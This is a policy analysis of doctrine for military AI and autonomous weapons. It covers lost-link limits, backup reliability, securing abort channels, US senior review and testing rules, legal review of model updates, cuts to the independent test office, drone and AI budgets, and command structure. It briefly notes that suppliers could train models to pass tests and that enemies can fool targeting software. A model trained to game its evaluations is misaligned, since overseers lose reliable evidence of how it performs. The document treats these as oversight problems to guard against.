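Weapons already in use behave very differently when they lose their link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups. According to Just Security, each drone could then adjust its flight path without a radio signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, which would violate the 2012 American rule on lost links. The early Switchblade 600 would comply with that rule because it kept to the target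 its operator had chosen. The Spiderweb drones would also comply if they only ranked aircraft within the groups their operators had chosen.

### How far a weapon can go without contact

The longer a weapon may operate after losing its link, the larger the area it can endanger. Suppose a munition flies at 100 km/h and may continue for ten minutes without its link. It can travel 16.7 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 870 square kilometres. With a two-minute limit, the radius is 3.3 km and the area about 35 square kilometres.

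The area a munition could be in grows with the square of both its flight time and its speed, so cutting the time to a fifth cuts the area to a twenty-fifth. A munition that flies at 200 km/h for ten minutes could be anywhere in about 3,500 square kilometres.

The full circle is the worst case. A munition whose navigation still works can stay inside the boundary set in its order, so the circle matters most when the link and navigation fail together.

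Planners can also start from a distance and work out the time limit. If the nearest village is 5 km from the edge of the ordered area, a munition flying at 100 km/h could reach it in three minutes, or in about 2 minutes 20 seconds with a 30 km/h tailwind. The limit has to be shorter still, because the munition takes time to detect that the link is lost, and at 100 km/h a ten-second delay adds nearly 300 metres.

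Short limits make munitions less effective. Where jamming is heavy, links may often drop, and a munition that aborts after two minutes without contact may seldom reach a target. A doctrine can reduce this problem by setting separate limits for flying and attacking. It might give the munition ten minutes to climb, or to return to where it last had contact, but no authority to start an attack during that time. The large circle would then show where the munition might crash, and a crash is much less dangerous than a strike.

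### How much a backup helps

Suppose a command post's targeting system works 99% of the time, and the unit buys a second, equally reliable one. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at once is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so at least one works 99.99% of the time.

Failures are rarely independent, though. If a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that takes down both, shared failures alone leave the unit without either system for 0.001 of the time. The remaining failures overlap by chance for another 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081, of the time. The total is about 0.00108, so at least one system works only about 99.9% of the time, and the unit is without both for more than ten times as long as it would be if failures were independent.

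| Arrangement | Share of time with nothing working | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two systems, independent failures | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two systems, a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% | 9.5 hours |
| Three systems, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.100% | 8.8 hours |
| Two systems, a twentieth of failures shared | 0.059% | 5.2 hours |

Adding a third identical system prevents less than an hour of downtime a year, while halving the shared causes of failure prevents more than four hours. Money for resilience should therefore go first to making the backup different from the main system, with its own power supply, data link and software. Extra copies don't protect against a fault in a common map file, or against a supplier that can disable a model used by both systems. However, a different backup needs its own spare parts and training, and operators will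 know it less well.

The switch between the systems can also fail. If it fails to bring in the backup one time in twenty, that adds 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, which is more than four hours of downtime a year. All these figures are peacetime averages, and they are a poor guide if an enemy times an attack for when both systems are down or causes both to fail.

### Manual fallback and drills

Planning software can fail safe by offering no recommendations. Wei and Shu say such a system "fails closed", and warn that it remains "strategically brittle" if the force has no replacement. The last fallback is people working by hand, who can do far less than the software did. With Maven, about 20 people did the work of a 2,000-strong targeting cell. By hand, the same 20 might manage 1% of their usual output, or 10 targets a day instead of 1,000.

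A doctrine should therefore rank the tasks a unit continues when the software fails. Protecting friendly troops under attack would probably come first, and work on new fixed targets last. The unit also needs current offline copies of the no-strike list and the positions of friendly forces. Without them, it should not strike, except perhaps in self-defense against an enemy it can see.

Manual control does not suit every failure. The Senate framework calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable it, but an operator cannot fly a distant drone by hand over a jammed link. The requirement makes sense only for weapons with a crew beside them or a second working link. Even a crew beside a ship's gun may be too slow to aim it at a missile a few seconds away. For both the drone and the gun, the automatic response to the fault matters more than the manual controls.

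Formal tests before purchase can establish whether the equipment works, but only drills keep a crew able to use it. During exercises, someone outside the crew should cut the link, corrupt a sensor feed or shut down the main system without warning, and record:

- how long the crew took to notice
- whether each abort took effect before the weapon would have hit
- whether the backup kept every rejected target off its list
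- how many targets the unit processed by hand in a full shift
- whether the crew returned to normal operation without reviving an old approval.

A monthly drill seems reasonable for a unit in the field, with a full shift of manual work at least twice a year. Units should also log false alarms. A crew that sees an intrusion warning every week will probably start to ignore it, and an enemy could set off false warnings to make that happen.

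### When the override becomes the enemy's way in

An enemy can attack any channel that lets an operator stop or redirect a weapon. The directive's 2012 text referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text broadened this to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which also includes an enemy who feeds a weapon false data without taking it over. An off switch also makes it harder to meet NSPM-11's requirement that no adversary or company be able to disable American military AI, since anyone who obtains the right credentials can use the switch.

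The best protection for an abort channel is to let it carry only an abort command, so that an enemy who breaks into it can waste a munition but cannot choose a new target. Commands that select a target or widen the weapon's operating area should use a separate channel and require stronger checks, such as approval by a second person. The weapon should verify who sent each command and reject copies of old ones, because an enemy may record a genuine abort and transmit it again the next day. Each weapon also needs its own key, so that capturing one does not let the enemy stop the others.

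Whether a weapon should accept a doubtful stop command depends on how dangerous it is to stop that weapon. Accepting one may be tolerable for a loitering munition, but it would be disastrous for a ship's missile defence, because an enemy could send a false stop just before its missiles arrive. The ship's system should accept a stop only from the physical switch or from an authenticated console on board.

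An enemy can also exploit a fail-safe rule without breaking any code. If munitions abandon their attacks whenever the link drops, placing a jammer beside a rocket launcher is a cheap way to protect it. This is the strongest argument for letting a munition finish an attack that an operator has already approved. But the operator then can't call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the launcher. A commander could accept that risk in open country and refuse it in a town, and should make the choice in the strike order, before the jamming starts.

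A command that stops every drone in a force at once presents the same problem on a larger scale. It would be valuable if a software update made them all misidentify targets, but an enemy with a single stolen credential could use it to ground the whole fleet. Issuing it should require two officers at separate sites, and systems defending people under attack should be exempt. Before fielding weapons that need senior review, the department has to show that it can reprogram them fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The route for software updates needs at least as much protection as the stop command, because an enemy who gained access to it could change the target list, the boundary and the abort function together.

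## Testing, legal review and approval before use

Safeguards such as a boundary, an abort link or a fail-safe response protect people only if they work, so a doctrine has to state who checks them before troops rely on them. In the United States, testers try out the system and lawyers review it. For some autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also approve the system before development and again before fielding.

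### The senior review, step by step

Directive 3000.09 sends an autonomous weapon to senior review unless its intended use is exempt. The Department of Defense's 2023 text exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, by engaging equipment in sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by engaging equipment
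- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Any other autonomous weapon goes through five steps:

1. **Classification.** The armed service that wants the weapon works out whether an exemption applies. A standing working group can advise it. If the service claims an exemption, it should document the reason before development and again before fielding.
2. **Approval to develop.** The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They verify that it leaves room for human judgment, keeps to the commander's limits, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
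3. **Building and testing.** The service develops the weapon and tests it.
4. **Approval to field.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two officials decide again. They now need results: tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, a system for monitoring changes in its data and surroundings, and a finished legal review.
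5. **Return after changes.** The weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval.

The department's independent test director sends a representative to the working group but is not one of the approving officials.

The first review comes fairly late. Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes field experiments. The second review is harder to avoid because the directive defines fielding as any operational use, even of a prototype.

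Some of the exemptions from senior approval are broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval as long as the cannon targeted equipment, even though an enemy tank usually has people inside. Paul Scharre of CNAS pointed out that the 2023 text also exempts networked defences located away from the base they protect. If the network fails, the supervisor may be unable to see what the weapon is doing.

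Any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require the officials to carry out the review later. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so a weapon that is urgently needed should still go through both. A state copying this clause should add a time limit, perhaps 90 days, and require the skipped review before it expires.

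Outsiders know little about how the department has used this process. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no programme had met the criteria in seven years, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that had. In January 2023 the department told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons, and no later official count is known. The number could plausibly be low, because the most advanced projects, such as the Navy's uncrewed ships, were still experiments in 2023. The department could publish yearly totals of approvals, refusals and waivers without revealing anything about a weapon's design.

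### Verification, validation and operational testing

Verification checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A seeker might meet a specification to recognise 95% of rocket launchers in daylight and still be useless to a unit that fights at night. Developmental testing is meant to find faults while the design can still change. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions, ideally against people playing the enemy.

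The directive requires all of this for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme uses. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and try to break into the software. After the first operational test, they must also check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features.

Models that learn from data fit this scheme badly. Engineers can specify how a launch-control program should respond to each command, but nobody can list every picture in which a launcher might appear, so testers can only try a sample. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. A new version might recognise camouflaged launchers better but start to confuse them with crane lorries. Engineers could not find this problem by reading the code, because the change is in the model's numerical weights and the code may be identical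 in both versions.

The directive's more specific retesting rules apply to new operating states and to changes in how a system moves between states. Retraining a model might change neither, since the munition would still search, track and attack in the same order. The directive's general rule on later changes does cover retraining, but it doesn't specify how much testing is appropriate. A doctrine should require a defined set of tests whenever a model's weights change.

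If a model kept learning during operations, troops would be using a version that nobody had tested. It is safer to freeze the model in the field, send the data home, and retrain and test it there.

Testing only the model can miss faults in the data it depends on. According to press accounts, outdated records led to the Minab school strike. To catch such records, testers would have to run the whole system, including its databases, on sites whose use had recently changed.

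### How many trials are enough

The number of trials depends on how rare failures need to be. If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Suppose a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. The test must be long enough that a system failing exactly that often would pass at most 5% of the time:

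0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failure. A test that allows one failure must also include the chance of exactly one:

0.999^n + n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

This takes about 4,740 trials. A longer test is less likely to reject a good system by bad luck, as the last column shows.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system failing once in 10,000 uses passes |
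|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before they start. If they plan for 3,000 trials, see one failure and then continue to 4,740, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a system used 1,000 times a day would fail about once a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. Frequent updates require still more testing. If a supplier replaces the model every month and each version needs 3,000 new trials, testers must complete 100 a day, which they could do in simulation but hardly with live munitions.

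### Field conditions and a hostile opponent

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Neither is likely to be quite true.

Suppose testers make 30 flights and score 100 images from each, for 3,000 results. Images from the same flight share weather, light and terrain, so their results are not independent. If the correlation between results from the same flight is 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 3,000 results then provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. Even if the testers find no failures, they can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 90.

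Conditions in the field may differ from those in the test. A system might fail once in 5,000 uses in clear air but once in 50 in smoke. If 1% of the trials involve smoke, the average failure rate is about 1 in 2,500, well within the limit. In a battle where smoke affects 30% of uses, the rate rises to about 1 in 160. Testers should therefore report results for each condition separately, and the approval should cover only the conditions they tested.

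The average is even less informative against an enemy, because random trials estimate how often failures occur when nobody is trying to cause them. An opponent who finds that a certain paint pattern makes the software mistake a bus for a launcher, or a launcher for a bus, will use it every time. Three thousand successful trials provide almost no evidence about that pattern if none of them included it.

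The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In practice this means giving a team acting as the adversary time and access to look for weaknesses, then letting it try again after engineers fix what it found. The results can't be turned into a failure rate, so the officials deciding on approval need a list of the attacks that worked and the time and equipment each one took.

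### Legal review when the model changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policies require weapons reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires them for acquiring, procuring or modifying autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

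A reviewer asks whether troops can direct the weapon at a military target, whether they can limit its effects, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty bans it. For an autonomous weapon, the answers to the first two questions depend heavily on test results.

Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system needs a legal review, and whether it needs another when its model is replaced. One argument against review is that the software applies no force and a commander still has to apply the law to each strike, so a new model, like a new map, is not a new weapon. The argument for review is that software that produces most of a force's target list is part of that force's method of warfare. On this view, a replacement model can change the method because it may mistake different things for targets.

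How much a new model matters depends on what the first review relied on. If a lawyer approved the system because tests showed that it rarely proposed schools as targets, a new model removes the basis for that approval. If the lawyer approved it because officers confirm every target with evidence from outside the system, the new model matters less, provided that officers actually do this. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that officers will do so when they are short of time or cannot see the evidence.

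A full review of every update would also be impractical if suppliers replace models several times a year. Lawyers would either hold up useful fixes or start signing without reading. A doctrine could deal with this by tying each approval to the facts behind it:

Each legal review must list the model version, data sources, target types and test results it relies on. A replacement model may be used if it passes the same tests within the same limits and a legal officer confirms this in writing. It needs a full review if it proposes a new type of target, uses a new kind of data or exceeds any limit.

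The testers should keep some of the test cases secret and replace them regularly, or suppliers may train their models to pass the test.

### The independent test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after failures that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. Directive 3000.09 relies on it to set standards for operational tests and to direct retesting after changes, so cutting the office weakens the directive even if its text stays the same.

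Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the testing office in May 2025. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), written with Representative Donald Norcross. The letter cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) includes a breakdown by team that accounts for only 89 of the earlier posts, but it also shows 30 after the cuts, then a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

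GAO credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, but the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle, some of it outside their expertise. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

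The gap is widest for fast-track programmes. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual purchasing steps. The auditors also worried that the services might be using this route to avoid operational tests. The directive still requires these tests for autonomous weapons on the fast track, but the service that wants the weapon may be the only one checking the results.

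The office also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Warren and Norcross argue that the law requires an unclassified version of each annual report.

The administration has proposed further cuts. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $336.1 million for the office in fiscal 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in fiscal 2027, a cut of two-thirds. If Congress granted the whole request, total funding for research, development and testing would rise from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion, and the office's share would fall from about 0.16% to about 0.03%.

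Congress has so far reversed little of this. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but Warren and Norcross contend that the department is not meeting the act's requirements. A draft spending bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the office $127.4 million in fiscal 2027, $15 million more than the request but 62% below the previous year. The House Appropriations Committee approved the defence spending bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026).

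No full-year figure had been settled by 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed stopgap funding until 19 March 2027 and contained no full-year defence spending bill. Stopgap laws normally keep spending near the previous year's rate, so this one would probably postpone the cut.

The separate defence authorisation bill, which does not provide the money, has several sections on testing. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives printed on 8 December includes:

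- Section 212, on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The heading in the earlier House version, as listed by Bill Sponsor, mentions only the deputy directors, so negotiators may have added the reports after the office withdrew them.
- Section 217, on a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs. A department-owned repository could prevent another loss of access like the one in 2025.
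- Section 218, on improving an alternative test pathway for certain programmes, which came from the Senate version.
- Section 225, on test and training corridors for small drones.
- Section 227, on developing and testing low-cost weapons.

### Learning after fielding

Testing before use will miss some failures, so the force needs a way to learn from them. The directive requires the services to monitor fielded weapons and the test office to set standards for collecting the data. A doctrine should extend these requirements to decision-support tools. For each use, a log should record the model version, the age and source of the data, the software's recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome.

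The Senate committee's June framework called for a repository of failures and near misses, which a test-data repository like the one in Section 217 would not necessarily provide. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. For example, a reviewer might reject a proposed target that turns out to be a clinic, or an operator might abort an attack with two seconds left. Someone outside the programme office should run the repository, and commanders should not be able to use an honest report to punish the person who made it. The repository should also record the total number of uses, since ten incidents in 100 uses are much more worrying than ten in 100,000.

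The doctrine should fix the triggers for suspension in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep a particular system running. Three seem reasonable:

- The system engages a person or object that its commander did not intend to attack. Every unit using that version stops using the mode involved until investigators find the cause.
- Failures exceed what the approval allowed for. With an approved rate of 1 in 1,000 and 2,000 uses in a month, a unit should expect two failures. Six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so six is a sensible trigger.
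- The version or data source in use does not match the approval, or the unit has stopped sending logs.

A ship's missile defence should switch to narrower limits. Any commander should be able to suspend a system, but only someone who is not responsible for the programme's schedule should be able to restore it.

The repository could also supply much of the evidence for the yearly review of Directive 3000.09. Reviewers could check which exemptions led to incidents, whether any waivers became permanent and whether the suspension thresholds were too tight or too loose.

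### The case for faster approval and the case against

In his 2025 order, Hegseth called some of the test office's work "redundant, nonessential" and concluded that the office slows the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He also promised savings of more than $300 million a year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the budget, since the office spent only $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 and the latest request would cut $224 million.

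The argument about speed is stronger than the one about money. Troops who wait for a weapon may die without it, and an enemy may change its tactics before a year-long test ends. Delay can also prolong errors. Suppose an update would reduce wrong identifications from 2% to 1% of 400 recommendations a day. Each day of testing would then leave four extra errors for reviewers to catch, or 120 over a 30-day month.

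The case against is that an update can be worse than the version it replaces, and a network can deliver it to every unit on the same day. If the new model's error rate were 5%, the force would face 12 more errors a day than before, and its reviewers would not expect them. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight. A programme office has a schedule to meet, which is a reason to have someone else judge whether its product works.

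Some changes would make testing faster without weakening it. In a separate review, GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short rounds and getting regular feedback from users. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of them.

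A force can also release updates to AI models in stages. It first tests the new version on a stored set of past failures, then runs it in "shadow mode" beside the old one, recording the new version's recommendations but hiding them from operators. One unit then uses it for a week before the rest receive it. An update that only fixes a known fault or narrows what a system may attack could go through these stages in days. An update that adds a type of target, a source of data or the authority to fire should wait for the full tests and legal review, and for the senior review if the directive requires one.

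## Allocating money and people

Trials, legal reviews and operator training take money and people. Governments decide most of the amounts in yearly budgets, but a doctrine can set rules that those budgets have to follow.

### What a doctrine can settle

A doctrine should not state sums of money, which would be out of date within a year. In the United States it could not supply them anyway, because only Congress can. The yearly authorisation act only recommends amounts, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. Within those limits, a doctrine can settle:

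- Priorities: what to fund first when the budget is smaller than the plan. A force might test the systems it already uses before it buys more.
- Minimum shares: the least each programme must spend on testing, training and upkeep.
- Power to move funds: who may shift money, up to what amount, and whom they must tell.
- Ownership: one named official who answers for a system from purchase to retirement, including its model updates, its operators' training and its record of failures. Without an owner, the office that bought the system can declare success on the day of delivery.

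American officials have limited freedom to move funds. Reprogramming shifts money within an account, and a transfer shifts it between accounts. Congress caps transfers each year, and its defence committees expect to approve large reprogrammings beforehand. These rules change slowly. In its report on the fiscal 2026 budget, the House Appropriations Committee (2025) told the Department of Defense to keep following fiscal 2008 guidance for weapons accounts. A doctrine can add to these restrictions but cannot loosen them.

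### The American figures for fiscal 2027

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides this into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress provides through its yearly spending bills, and $350 billion of mandatory money. The department wanted Congress to provide the mandatory part through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The mandatory part included most of the money requested for drones and AI.

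The largest item was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. According to Breaking Defense (2026), DAWG absorbed Replicator, the Biden administration's effort to buy thousands of cheap drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives DAWG's fiscal 2026 budget as $225.9 million. The request for fiscal 2027 was $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

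| Item | Discretionary request | Mandatory request | Amounts in the regular bills by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG | $1.0bn | $53.6bn | $1.0bn in all three bills |
| Artificial Intelligence Arsenal | None | $29.5bn | None |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | $0.38bn | $0.05bn | House authorisation $0.38bn; Senate committee authorisation $0.75bn; House committee spending bill $0.28bn |
| Uncrewed undersea vehicles | $0.58bn | None | House authorisation $0.61bn; Senate committee authorisation $0.84bn; House committee spending bill $0.61bn |

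The Senate Appropriations Committee offered more in November. Its *Defense, 2027* describes a draft with $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion of discretionary money for DAWG. If that comes on top of the $1 billion requested, DAWG would get about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted.

Congress had enacted none of these figures by 8 December. If the stopgap bill it was considering held DAWG to the previous year's rate, the group would get about 0.4% of the request. The mandatory money also looked unlikely to pass. In August, Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* reported that no defence committee had taken up the $350 billion proposal. Republicans were working on a smaller bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to cover the costs of the Iran war. In late October, *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026)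 still listed both the regular budget and reconciliation as business for Congress after the midterm elections.

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, defended the mandatory request as a one-time increase that would give the department more flexibility about when to commit the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the department had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. Stopgap laws also do not extend programmes funded this way.

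The appropriators' argument is especially strong for AI. A force can buy drones with a single payment, but it has to retrain their models, replace their operators and repeat their tests every year. If one-time money pays for the purchase, the rest has to come from the yearly budget, where testing and training are easy to cut.

Reconciliation money is also harder to trace. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2025 law funded broad purposes as well as specific weapons, without the usual statement linking each provision to a budget line. But Congress has other ways to keep control. The Senate committee's authorisation bill would restrict DAWG's funds and the defence secretary's travel budget until the department submits reports required by earlier laws.

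### Why the totals differ

After the April budget briefing, DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than $70 billion for drones and Bloomberg Government reported $75 billion. Both totals include money for weapons that shoot drones down. The $54.6 billion figure covers only DAWG, and the $53.6 billion figure leaves out DAWG's discretionary money.

None of these figures measures AI spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance, training and sustainment, so it would also pay for spare parts and for drones that a person flies by remote control. The total apparently excludes some unmanned efforts, since the Navy's uncrewed vessels have their own budget lines. A drone total may also exclude targeting software such as Maven.

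The Artificial Intelligence Arsenal and DAWG together come to $84.1 billion. Adding the Arsenal to Bloomberg Government's drone total instead gives $104.5 billion, assuming no overlap. Both officials who want to look ambitious and critics of the spending can cite the larger figure.

Even for a single product, the amount reported as AI spending depends on what is counted. Suppose a force buys 10,000 drones at $50,000 each, including $2,000 for the software that recognises targets. AI spending is $500 million if the whole drone counts as AI and $20 million if only the software does. A doctrine should require both figures every year, and it should define AI spending using the same list of functions that determines which systems its rules cover. Otherwise a system could count as AI in the budget but not be covered by the rules on AI.

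### Britain, France and China

Britain and France publish usable figures, though for different periods. In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the British government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the current parliament, which can last up to five years. It also committed at least 10% of the equipment budget to new technologies such as drones and AI. This minimum protects spending on new technology when older programmes overrun their budgets, but a ministry could meet it partly by relabelling what it already buys. It also does not protect funding for the tests that new technology needs.

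Under France's 2023 military programming law, planned spending for 2024 to 2030 is about €413 billion. About €5 billion of that (1.2%) is for drones, or roughly €700 million a year. In 2024 the French armed forces ministry announced a separate AI agency with about €300 million a year. The French figures are easier to interpret than the American ones because drone and AI funding are kept separate.

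DAWG's $1 billion of discretionary money is about what Britain or France plans to spend in a year. The full request would be around fifty times as much. The comparison is rough, partly because the American services also buy drones from their own budgets.

China publishes no figure for military AI spending. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), researchers at CSET estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is now years old, and it omits secret contracts because it was based on 343 AI-related contracts in public procurement records from 2020. China's total military spending is also uncertain. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military put it at 40% to 90% above the official budget. True spending on AI could be several times the CSET estimate, so a state that tries to match China's spending has no reliable figure to use.

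### A central command or control by each service

Hegseth changed his plan for organising drone forces several times in 2026. In the spring, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, he proposed a sub-unified command, a smaller headquarters under an existing one. In July he ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command.

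A portfolio manager oversees a group of purchasing programmes but does not command troops. The new US Autonomous Warfare Command would do both. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth's promise to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and reports that the command would have "service-like authorities". These are powers, such as buying equipment, that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. The nearest existing model is US Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and buys its own specialised equipment but gets its people from the services. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that the new command would also work through the services, each of which will set up a component command.

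The team setting up the command has a year to do it. Its memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set these dates:

- 4 December 2026: tell the services to create career fields for robotics
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's purchasing and service-like powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate the first permanent commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can begin its work.

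The U.S. Senate's June authorisation bill would create a similar body, the United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. A Senate staffer quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) said war was changing so fast that "we need some measure of centralization here". The staffer expected the services to take over preparing drone forces "sometime in the future". The Senate Armed Services Committee did not say in its December announcement whether the negotiated bill still includes the command.

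The argument for centralising drone purchases is that drones change within months, while each service runs its own purchasing process and wants to protect its funding for ships, tanks or aircraft. A single buyer can order in bulk and require all the services' drones to use the same data links. It can also collect failure reports from the whole force, so that the Navy learns of a fault the Army found last week.

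But ordinary units use most small drones. An infantry company needs drones that suit its own radios and tactics, and a distant headquarters may be slow to learn when they don't. If a central buyer chooses the wrong design, every unit gets it. Hegseth wants to move money and decisions closer to front-line units, which is hard to reconcile with putting a new four-star headquarters above them.

The Senate's appropriators lean toward the opposite approach from its Armed Services Committee and spread the extra drone money across the services. The department also may not lack powers. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used its existing flexible authorities. If slow officials are the problem, a new headquarters may not solve it, because it may employ many of the same people.

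The most serious danger is biased testing, because a command that buys drones, fights with them and judges whether they work has a strong incentive to be lenient. The Senate version would give the command some testing powers and limited purchasing powers. Those powers would be useful for quick trials of new ideas, but testers outside the command should still decide whether a weapon is fit for combat.

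A sensible division would give the central body the common software, data standards, bulk orders and failure records, and leave operators and training to the services. The House bill would direct the department to write formal doctrine for autonomous systems and formations, according to DroneLife (2026), and that doctrine could assign each of these jobs. It should also state when the central body hands over its work. A handover "sometime in the future" gives that body no reason to finish, whereas a review after three years would at least force someone to justify keeping it.

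### Operators, testers, lawyers and engineers

Even with enough money, a force cannot always get skilled people in time. If one team can run ten live trials a day, it needs 300 working days, or more than a year, to run 3,000. A second team cuts that to about seven months if the force has another range and more trained testers.

Lawyers can become a bottleneck too. Suppose a force has ten AI systems, each gets a new model from its supplier every month, and a legal officer needs two days to confirm that a model stays within its approved limits. The checks would take 240 days a year, slightly more than one lawyer can work. If the force plans for twenty systems but only one lawyer, it will have to skip about half the checks.

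Engineers are the hardest staff to keep because AI companies can pay them far more than an army can. A force can rely on contractors for much of the work, but it needs enough engineers of its own to tell whether a contractor's explanation of a failure makes sense. The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives printed on 8 December includes a section on hiring experts at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds early research. The offices that test and maintain finished systems need similar help.

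NSPM-11, the June presidential memorandum, calls for a talent reserve and an AI curriculum. A reserve could supply specialists for a sudden task, such as finding out why a new model has started to confuse buses with rocket launchers. It is less suited to daily work, and reservists should not investigate models made by their usual employers. The curriculum should differ by job. Operators need practice at catching wrong recommendations, lawyers need to understand what a test result can prove, and commanders need to know what they give up when they widen a system's limits.

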